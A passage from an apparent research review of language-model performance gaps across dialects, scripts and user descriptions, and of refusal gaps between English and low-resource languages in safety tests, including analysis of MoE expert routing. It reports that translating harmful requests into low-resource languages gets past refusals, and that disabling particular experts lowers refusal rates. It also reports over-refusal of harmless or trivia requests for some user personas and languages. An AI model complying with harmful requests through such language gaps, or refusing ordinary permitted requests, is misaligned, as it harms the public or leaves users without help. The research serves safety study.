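To test whether the tokenizer causes the gap, Yang split both versions of each problem into single characters. The gap widened in five of nine smaller models and narrowed in the other four. These models had learned from normally tokenized text, so the test cannot rule out an effect of the tokenizer during training. But in a related comparison, random character errors lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, against 3.1 for African American English, even though the errors probably break up more words than dialect spelling does. Small differences in meaning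 between the two versions could also contribute to the gap, because Yang checked only the two other text collections for changes in meaning.

Scarce training text is a more likely cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. The upper figure is close to Lithuanian's share of a recent web crawl. Yang found that nine base models typically gave the correct next token about 43% lower probability in African American English than in standard English.

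A dialect can be unfamiliar to a model without needing more tokens. Singaporean English took fewer tokens than standard English, but it was the least predictable of the five dialects Yang tested. A rule-based program generated the Singaporean English text, so real Singaporean writing might give a different result.

Models may also transfer less from standard English to a dialect than the shared vocabulary suggests. Yang calculated how training on each problem would change a model's parameters. The changes from the standard English and dialect versions of the same problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.

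### Arabic dialects and romanized text

*Nile-Chat* (2025) describes Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters, as widespread in informal messages, especially among young people. Changing the script can reduce accuracy far more than changing the dialect of English. When Altıntaş and colleagues wrote Chinese questions in Latin letters, their models lost an average of 60% of their accuracy, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 20%.

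The effect of romanizing the input varies widely between models. In *When Similar Means Different* (2026), a test of related Arabic and Hebrew words, romanization lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 33 points but raised Aya-23-8B's by 16.3. Differences in how much romanized text the models were trained on may explain part of the contrast.

Models also have trouble with the dialects themselves. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025) reports that two open models did poorly at writing Tunisian speech in Arabic script. Other models did better but tended to replace Tunisian words with standard Arabic ones, which can keep the meaning but lose the dialect.

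Token counts again do not fully explain differences in performance. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found about 2.4 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.5 to 1.6 in English, but some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, performed fairly steadily in Arabic. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) links Llama-3.2's poor results to a tokenizer that seems to turn Arabic letters into unrelated Latin characters. The paper's example is weak evidence of a fault, because tokenizers of this kind normally display each Arabic letter's two bytes as two such characters.

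The only routing measurement directly relevant to spelling comes from Bandarkar and colleagues. They found that routing diverged much less between romanized and standard Arabic than between unrelated languages such as Bengali and French, even in the middle layers. The two scripts share few tokens, so the similarity probably reflects meaning or grammar that the model has recovered from the text. But the romanized sentences come from FLORES, whose formal text differs from Arabizi chat messages in vocabulary and spelling. Similar routing also doesn't guarantee that the model is equally accurate in both scripts.

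Routing could work differently in the last layers, where Khandelwal and colleagues found that it follows shared vocabulary. If this also holds within a language, those layers would route romanized and standard Arabic differently, but would route English dialects in much the same way because they share most of their tokens.

*MixtureKit* (2025) describes an Egyptian Arabic MoE model that gives each script its own experts by combining networks trained separately on Arabic and Latin script. The Arabic-script network scored 53.2 on Arabic-script tests and 44.6 on Latin-script ones, while the Latin-script network scored 48.9 and 48.1. A dense model of the same size for both scripts scored 53.0 and 49.1, so a model can handle both scripts well without separate experts.

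### Prompts in less fluent English

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a language model to translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of proficiency. The researchers graded the prompts from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary, grammar and spelling, then collected answers from 34 open-weight models. Each additional point on one of these qualities was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, answers from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

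The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. Prompts with low content grades are vague and have few details, so missing information may explain part of the loss in quality. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meaning, better content, vocabulary and spelling were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. A language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with those of two human raters (a rank correlation of 0.55).

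### Descriptions of the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave models the same multiple-choice questions but varied the short user biography placed before them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described a user with little schooling or a non-native English speaker. On science questions, GPT-4's losses for less educated users were small and not statistically significant.

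Claude refused to answer users whose biographies described them as less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than they did without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may exaggerate the effect. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

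*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test that included two MoE models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Some user descriptions fitted the question, such as a medical researcher asking about medicine, and others were unrelated to it. The table gives percent accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

| Model | No description | Fitting description | Unrelated description |
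|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

The question has the same tokens in all three columns, so its token count cannot explain these changes. Prompt length alone cannot explain them either, because fitting descriptions also lengthen the prompt but tend to raise accuracy. The effect varies by question type. On general trivia, DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.3% both with no description and with an unrelated one.

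Many of the errors were refusals or claims of ignorance. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was correct, and in 868 of them the model claimed not to know. One model refused to tell a user described as a safecracker which country calls its parliament the Vouli, on the grounds that safecracking is illegal.

User descriptions that suggest little education did not always lower accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.5% on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, for users described as having a basic reading level, compared with 54.7% without a description. But on PubMedQA, it scored 57.6% for users described as having little expertise in the subject, such as high-school students, compared with 53.2% without a description.

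How users reveal their identity also affects refusals. Haq and Saldías found that Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users described themselves as Black than when they described themselves as White. They also report that refusals fell sharply when users gave dialect cues without a description, but most of that drop seems to come from leaving out the description. Out of about 2,200 prompts in each condition, the model evaded 630 when users stated that they were Black. Without a description, it evaded 116 when the instruction was in African American English and 95 when it was in standard English. Nearly 98% of the refusals in the study were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, and the other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

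### Real chat histories

Most users don't describe themselves explicitly, so in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations. Even where groups of users differed significantly, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most two of 50 yes-or-no questions. Recommended salaries differed by at most $883 between groups, but individual conversations could shift them by up to $20,000.

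Kimi K2.6, an MoE model, inferred users' English proficiency better than a baseline that always guesses the most common group (an F1 score of 70.4 against 58.9), but did worse than that baseline on education (33.0 against 59.7). Yet proficiency and education were among the traits for which the answers of three other models differed least. The subject of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than users' demographic traits did.

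These results suggest that experiments with written biographies overstate how differently models treat users in ordinary chats. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly reports that conversation histories written by a language model had an especially strong effect on answers. But Neplenbroek and colleagues measured advice rather than factual accuracy or refusals, so their findings do not directly contradict the biography studies. Assistants that remember earlier chats could also learn more about a user than they would from a single conversation.

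### How topics affect routing

Bandarkar and colleagues compared how English mathematics problems and medical text were routed with how general English sentences were routed. Routing diverged most in the middle layers and less in the early and late layers, the reverse of the pattern for languages. The differences between topics were also smaller than those between languages.

The contrast suggests that the outer layers mostly handle the form of the text and the middle layers its content. An English mathematics problem and an English news report use many of the same words and grammar, so they can share experts in the first and last layers, but they require different knowledge and reasoning in the middle layers. Translations of one problem, by contrast, have the same content in different forms. Some of the difference between topics may come from format, because the mathematics and medical collections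 contain instructions and answers while the general text does not.

An expert that often runs on mathematics can have many other uses. *RouterInterp* (2026) identified the features of a text that best predict when each expert will run, and grouped these features into about 50 clusters by similarity. A typical expert's features came from about 11 of these clusters in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. This result comes from late layers, so experts in the middle layers could be more specialised by topic.

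If one group of users asks more medical questions than another, its text will tend to reach different experts even if the model treats both groups identically. A study of routing in real chats would therefore have to compare questions on the same topics.

### Testing routing by dialect and user group

No published study appears to have measured routing by English dialect or by user group. The problems Yang used would suit such a test because each exists in both African American and standard English. Researchers could run both versions through Qwen3-30B-A3B and calculate the routing divergence in each layer. They would also need a standard English paraphrase of each problem as a control, since any change in wording can alter the routing. Misrouting would become a plausible cause of the gap if the dialect version diverged from the standard version more than the paraphrase did, and if this difference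 were largest on problems the model solved only in standard English.

For user groups, the comparison can be more precise because the question's tokens stay the same. Researchers could place different biographies of equal length before a question and compare the experts chosen for each token in the question. Context can strongly affect those choices in at least some models. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in the first two routing steps, the experts chosen for the word "bank" overlapped by only 14% between a sentence about a river and one about finance. This result covers one word in one model, and Bandarkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which routing often depended little on context.

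A difference in routing would not prove that routing caused the worse answer. To test that, researchers could record which experts the model chooses for the question without a biography, then force it to use the same experts when the biography is included. If accuracy recovered, the choice of experts would be at least partly responsible. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be attention or how the experts process the changed input. Dense models such as Llama 3 8B have no routing, so a drop in their accuracy must have another cause.

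## How refusals differ between languages

Many models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. Small open-weight models often write garbled or irrelevant text instead of a refusal, while more capable models more often help with the harmful request. Developers have published few results in low-resource languages for their newest models, so the size of the problem in those models is largely unknown.

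### Measuring the refusal gap

The refusal gap is the difference between how often a model refuses the same harmful requests in English and in another language $L$:

$$\text{gap}_L = R_{\text{en}} - R_L$$

where $R$ is the share of the requests that the model refuses. The gap alone does not show what the model did when it failed to refuse. It may have given harmful help, or it may have misunderstood the request and written something useless. A test also needs harmless requests, because a model may refuse those too, which researchers call over-refusal. A model that refuses everything in Swahili has no refusal gap, but it is useless to Swahili speakers.

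The table gives invented results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each language.

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refusals | 90 | 30 |
| Harmful requests: harmful help | 10 | 8 |
| Harmful requests: failures to understand | 0 | 62 |
| Harmless requests: over-refusals | 3 | 20 |

A test that scores answers only as harmful or not harmful rates the model 90% safe in English and 92% safe in the other language, even though its refusal rates differ by 60 points. The safety score in the other language is high because the model did not understand 62 of the 100 harmful requests. It gave harmful help in 8 of the 38 cases it did understand. If it understood all 100 requests and this proportion stayed the same, it would help with about 21. The refusal gap overstates the danger if readers assume that all 70 answers without a refusal were dangerous.

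### Somali

According to *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), researchers showed in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests substantially more often when the requests were translated into low-resource languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests from the same period, ChatGPT scored 99.0 for harmlessness in English but 62.6 in Bengali.

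The more recent *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) distinguishes between models giving harmful help and models failing to understand. Dahir gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali translations that a native speaker had checked. The requests came from two established English test sets and used no tricks to get around refusals. A language model classified each answer as refusing, complying or unclear. Dahir also tested the models on 50 harmless Somali requests and judged those answers by hand. Figures in the table are percentages.

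| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali: helpful answer | Harmless Somali: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2 | 0 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2 | 34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32 | 4 |

The refusal gaps range from 40 to 93 points, but most of the missing refusals were replaced by unclear answers, which were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Aya complied with 4 harmful requests in Somali and 17 in English, so a test that counted only compliance would rate it safer in Somali.

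Only nine of the 30 Somali answers that counted as compliance with harmful requests were coherent passages mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which also refused most often in Somali and gave the most helpful answers to harmless requests. A model with better command of a language can therefore both refuse more often and give more usable answers to harmful requests.

These results are weak evidence about current large models. All four models date from 2024, and Dahir ran three of them in a compressed form that may have weakened their Somali further. The models also received an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, which may have had more effect on English requests.

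### Internal signals in four African languages

A model could fail to refuse because it does not recognise a request as harmful. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for signs of this inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used harmful and harmless prompts in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they averaged the model's internal vectors for the harmful prompts and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is this difference in English and $r_L$ the difference in another language, the share of the English signal that the other language retains is

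$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

For example, if the English difference is (10, 0) and the Swahili one is (3, 4), Swahili retains 30% of the English signal.

The main results cover three models and four languages. The retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations and negative in six of those 11. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety training in English barely transfers to these languages.

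The study did not count refusals, so it does not measure a refusal gap. A low retained share could also mean that the model does not understand the prompt, or that it represents harm differently in that language. In the example above, the measure leaves out the 4 in the Swahili vector, although that component might also help the model detect harm.

### Languages with more refusals

Some models refuse more requests in low-resource languages, including harmless ones. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. They wrote 500 prompts in English about topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

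Refusals and ambiguous answers were more common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, while Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers. Over-refusal was worst for Mistral-7B in Punjabi, which refused 61.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 4–9% for models overall. Across all languages and prompts, 35.3% of Mistral-7B's answers were refusals, but 45.5% were still unsafe.

The labels make it hard to calculate a refusal gap between languages from these results. The guidelines for human annotators, which mirror GPT-4o's instructions, count an appropriate refusal of an unsafe request as "safe" but also have a separate label for refusals. So one language could appear to have more refusals than another partly because the judge chose between the two labels differently.

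The limit of 200 tokens per answer may also have affected some languages more than others. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits Odia so finely that 200 tokens hold about as much content as 21 tokens of English. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested an older Qwen model, whose tokenizer is probably similar, and classed 53.8% of its Odia answers as ambiguous, a category that includes incomplete answers. This was the highest rate in the study. They checked whether two other tokenizers failed to recognise any of the text, but this check cannot show whether the token limit cut answers short.

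Only 12.8% of prompts in the study received the same label in every language. Individual models were 58.0% to 84.8% consistent on another measure. The 12.8% figure is low partly because all 12 labels must match. If a judge mislabelled 10% of answers at random, even a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

### Comprehension in small and large models

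*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) shows how the problem changes as models get better at languages. The study covers AI agents, which are models that can use tools. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with the task. A model could refuse either before or after fetching the page. The researchers translated the requests into six languages but kept the pages in English.

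They also asked the models to summarise in English the goal of each request. Four small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals when requests were in English. In Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, they identified 10.0% to 48.4%, depending on the language. The larger open-weight models and the closed models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages.

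The next table compares English with the average for the same four languages. The last two columns show the share of answers that were harmful after the model fetched the page. All figures are percentages.

| Models | Fetched the page, English | Fetched the page, four languages | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 61.7 | 92.1 | 64.3 | 52.7 |
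| Two larger open-weight models | 33.1 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 62.8 |
| Four closed models | 39.1 | 70.9 | 46.5 | 60.7 |

The small models fetched the page much more often in the four languages but then gave fewer harmful answers. An automated check of their answers estimated that refusals stayed near 25% while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop did not come from more refusals. With copyright requests excluded, the small models gave harmful answers about as often as in English when they had understood the request (71.0% against 67.9%). When they had not understood it, the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. It may have stayed that high because the English page supplied much of the harmful content.

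The closed models understood more of the requests and were more harmful outside English. They both fetched the page and gave a harmful answer for 17.7% of harmful requests in English and 28.2% to 55.3% in the other languages. In Igbo, they fetched pages for 73.3% of harmful requests, up from 39.1% in English, but the rate for harmless requests was about 95% in both languages, so the increase was not just a general rise in page fetching.

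Models that understand a language better do not always give more harmful help in it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested several models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages well and rarely gave harmful help in any of them. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, which the paper links partly to poor comprehension.

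### The newest models

The closed models in the agent study date from 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. *Section 8*, an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from April 2026. The model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused only 0.06% of harmless ones. Results for harmful requests differed little between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. But all seven languages have a lot of text online, so the result may not extend to languages with less, such as Somali or Igbo.

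Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the models rarely over-refuse but give undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Its executive summary does not break these results down by language. The card also reports that output quality varies by language.

An overall safety score can hide a serious failure in one language. Yong and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, an early open-weight model that averaged 69.3 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. In 2025, they looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in multiple languages.

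The independent study *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 more recent American and Chinese models on borderline requests in eight languages, including Hindi and Swahili. Most requests were for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, without any harmful or illegal method. For each type of request, the average refusal rate differed by at most five percentage points between languages. Individual models refused requests noticeably more often in some languages than in others, but those languages varied by model, so the differences largely cancelled out.

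These results do not show that refusals of clearly harmful requests are just as even across languages. Martorell and colleagues also counted an answer as a refusal if it failed to engage with the request, so poor comprehension of Swahili could hide a gap in actual refusals between Swahili and the other languages. They excluded two models from the language comparison because the models' Swahili was unusable.

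Singapore's AI Safety Institute also led a joint test of safeguards with partners including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested five categories of harm. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that protection against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) was consistently the weakest, especially outside English, but gives no refusal rates by language. It also notes that public tests for the gravest risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, are mostly in English.

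A deployed product may have separate filters that block harmful requests or answers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately, because a failure in another language could come from either. A low refusal rate for the model alone may therefore overstate the risk to people who use the product.

### Sources of error

A bad translation can remove the harmful meaning from a request, so that a model is right to answer it, or make the request incomprehensible. Nawal and colleagues checked how much this mattered in Igbo, where the ten models fetched pages for harmful requests 27.5 percentage points more often than in English. When they kept only the translations that passed their strictest check, the difference was still 23.3 points, so translation errors explain only a small part of the difference. However, language models did the checking, and no native speakers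 reviewed the translated requests.

The method of classifying answers is a larger concern in some studies. Faruna reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The study's software detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", and it counted answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals. It would therefore have missed a longer refusal written in Igala.

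The prompts in Faruna's study also differed in framing. The English ones asked for harmful help directly, while many of the others presented the request as fiction, history or folklore. With only 14 prompts per language, one answer shifts the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. These problems could explain why Faruna's Yoruba result looks so much worse than the other study's result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the studies also tested different models.

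Language models judge answers better than phrase searches do, but their reliability varies. In the IndicSafe study, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the agent study, GPT-4o gave exactly the same harmfulness score as a native speaker for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speakers checked the scores in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. In the government test, judges and human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu, so a judge can be unreliable even in a language with plentiful training text.

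Dahir found that the judge and a native speaker agreed on all 74 answers checked, but most were easy to classify. The judge declined to classify 34 of the 800 answers, so Dahir labelled those by hand.

Even an accurately translated question may not resemble what people in a particular country would ask. The harm an answer can do also depends on local conditions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on biological materials, where information that is low-risk elsewhere could be more useful to an attacker.

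Oppong and colleagues tested the effect of cultural fit by having native speakers rewrite literal translations to suit local usage. The rewritten prompts retained less of the English signal in 10 of the 12 model-language combinations, but never by more than about three percentage points. Changing the language affected this internal measure far more than cultural rewriting did. Finding out whether rewriting has a larger effect on actual refusals would require counting how often the models refuse each version.

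## Whether routing explains the differences in refusal

Routing may contribute to the refusal gap in MoE models, but no experiment has shown that it causes the gap. Dense models, which have no router, also refuse less often in low-resource languages. In both kinds of model, the internal signal that marks a request as harmful often carries over to other languages in a weaker form, and the model fails to turn it into a refusal.

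The argument that routing is responsible rests on three claims:

- Refusal in an MoE model depends on particular experts.
- Harmful requests in low-resource languages reach those experts less often.
- The missing experts, rather than a problem earlier in the network, cause the model to comply.

There is good evidence that refusal depends partly on particular experts. Indirect evidence suggests that prompts in some languages are not routed to those experts, but nobody has directly tested whether this causes the differences in refusal.

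### Experts that support refusal

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao et al., 2025) examines which experts four MoE models use when they refuse harmful requests. It describes some experts whose outputs help distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and others that help produce the refusal. Disabling the second group, which had 2 to 12 experts per model, lowered refusal rates by about 20 to 22 percentage points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts lowered the rate from 93.6% to 71.6%. Disabling a different selection of 15 lowered it by only 7 points, so the effect depends on which experts are disabled. But the model still refused most requests, so other parts of the network must support refusal too.

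*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) also concludes that refusal is spread unevenly over the components of three MoE models, and that routing statistics do not reliably show where it is located. An expert that runs more often on harmful requests may therefore have little to do with refusing them.

Safety training can work by changing which experts process a request. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training made MoE models refuse more, but the gains collapsed when they restored the original routing. The training had apparently sent harmful requests to experts that already handled them safely, without correcting the other experts. This is strong evidence that the same request can get a safe or unsafe answer depending on which experts process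 it.

None of these three studies compares languages. Lai and colleagues found that disguised harmful requests activate different experts than plain ones do. Translation could have a similar effect, but their data do not show whether it does.

### How Sarvam-30B registers harm

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) looked for the source of the refusal gap in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major languages of India. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, and all but the first contain experts. The router picks six of 128 experts for each token, and another expert is always active. Kompella and Mahajan tested the model with requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one.

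Kompella and Mahajan calculated a harm direction for each language and layer by subtracting the average internal vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In layer 11, the direction was nearly the same in all six languages. Its cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The language of the text was also hardest to identify from the vectors in layer 11. A simple classifier identified it correctly 40% of the time there, compared with 99.6% in layer 1, 96% in layer 18 and 17% for random guessing.

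However, the harm signal was weaker outside English. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. A classifier trained to detect harm was also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

The change that produces a refusal comes in later layers and points in a different direction. Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's vectors when it refused with those when it complied. The difference between them grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. The model can therefore represent harm in two languages but refuse in only one.

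Strengthening the harm signal restored many of the missing refusals. When the researchers added the harm direction in layer 10 at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length restored about 13% of the missing refusals. Adding the harm direction in a single pass was not enough, because its effect on the likelihood of a refusal faded before the last layer. Steering worked well anywhere from layer 5 to layer 10 but restored only 29% of refusals in layer 14.

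These results are evidence against the routing explanation. The later layers can evidently produce refusals for many Indian-language requests once the harm signal is strong enough, so the experts needed for refusal are not permanently unavailable. But a router chooses experts based on the same vectors that the researchers altered. They did not hold the routing fixed, so the stronger signal may have worked partly by changing it.

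### What the experts contribute

Kompella and Mahajan also estimated how much each part of Sarvam-30B pushes toward refusal. In the last layer, the experts had the largest positive effect (+9.5), while attention had a nearly equal negative effect (−8.9). Much of the positive contribution came from the always-on expert and a few experts in layers 15 and 16. Every token passes through the always-on expert, so routing cannot keep Hindi text away from it.

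These estimates come only from answers in which the model refused, so they do not directly show what goes wrong when it complies. Changing the components gives some further evidence. Halving the contribution of the last layer's attention restored 54% of the missing refusals and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by only 9%. Doubling the contribution of the last layer's experts restored three of six refusals but more than doubled perplexity and degraded the text. At least in some cases, then, the experts on the existing route already push toward refusal, but attention outweighs them.

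### Expert use in English and Indian languages

The main evidence that routing differs on harmful requests comes from comparing lists of experts. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to whether a request was harmful. They measured the overlap between the English list and each Indian-language list with the ratio that Bandarkar and colleagues used to compare tokens. Two lists of ten that share six experts contain 14 different experts, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

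The average overlap was 0.43 in layer 11 and 0.027 in layer 18. Random lists would overlap by about 0.04. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian-language list in layer 11, and at most two in layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan call this a "candidate mechanism" for the refusal gap.

This comparison does not show how often Hindi requests reach the experts that support refusal in English. Each language may have its own refusal experts in the last layer, and these may work equally well. Or perhaps no expert in that layer responds reliably to harm. Chance would then largely determine each list, and the lists would hardly overlap even if all languages used the same experts. Splitting the English requests in half and comparing the list from each half would help to separate these possibilities. If those two lists also differed, the low overlap between languages would be weak evidence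 of a difference between them.

Lists of experts based on the type of harm, such as fraud or violence, had an overlap of 0.117 between languages in layer 18, the last layer. This is about three times the level expected by chance, so the method can find some experts that languages share in that layer.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that low overlap in the last layers is also normal for text unrelated to harm, even in languages that a model handles well. Overlap could explain the gap in refusals only if it were lower in the languages with fewer refusals, and Kompella and Mahajan do not report that comparison.

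On requests in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of Sarvam-30B's written reasoning was in Latin script, apparently because the model mostly reasoned in English. Even on these requests, English tokens could therefore reach the usual English experts while the model was deciding whether to refuse.

### Agreement with Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model complied with an average of 28% of the harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% of those in English. Expert overlap again peaked in the middle of the network and fell to the level expected by chance at the output. The experts in a late layer pushed the model toward refusal, and attention in an earlier layer pushed it away from refusal with equal strength.

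Amplifying the experts worked less well in Qwen3. It raised refusals by at most 24 points, to 59%, and stronger amplification made the text incoherent. Kompella and Mahajan attribute the difference to Qwen3's lack of an always-on expert, which forced them to amplify all the routed experts at once. They ran Qwen3 without written reasoning, so the comparison cannot confirm their finding that refusal builds up over many steps of generation.

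The shared harm signal in the middle layers is consistent with *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which reports that languages share safety features most in those layers. Refusal depends on language more in some of the models the paper examined than in others.

### The same gap in dense models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that three dense models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They tested 23 languages and classified them by their share of a large web crawl. The six low-resource languages, each with a share below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

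To see whether the models registered harm, Aziz and colleagues learned a single harm direction from ten high-resource languages. If $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests in one layer, and $h(x)$ is the vector at the last token of request $x$, the direction $v$ and the harmfulness score $s(x)$ are

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

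They then used the AUC to measure how well the score separates harmful from harmless requests in each language. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In several cases, the score separated the requests well, but the model rarely refused the harmful ones.

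Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, which could explain how a model can refuse fewer of them even when its scores separate harmful from harmless requests just as well. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5. In English, three harmful requests score 7, 8 and 9, and three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3. In Swahili, the harmful requests score 3, 4 and 6, and the harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2. The scores separate the two groups perfectly in both languages (an AUC of 1), but the model refuses all three harmful requests in English and only one in Swahili.

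The AUC may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so a few alarming words could distinguish them. This is less likely in the Sarvam-30B study, which pairs each harmless request with a harmful one that closely resembles it.

### Steering dense models toward refusal

Aziz and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to repair refusals without retraining the models. They trained a small classifier on ten directions derived from the high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They added the harm direction to the model's vectors when the classifier labeled a request harmful, and removed it when the label was harmless, to avoid over-refusal. The table gives average refusal rates in percent.

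| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmful, low-resource, steered | Harmless, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

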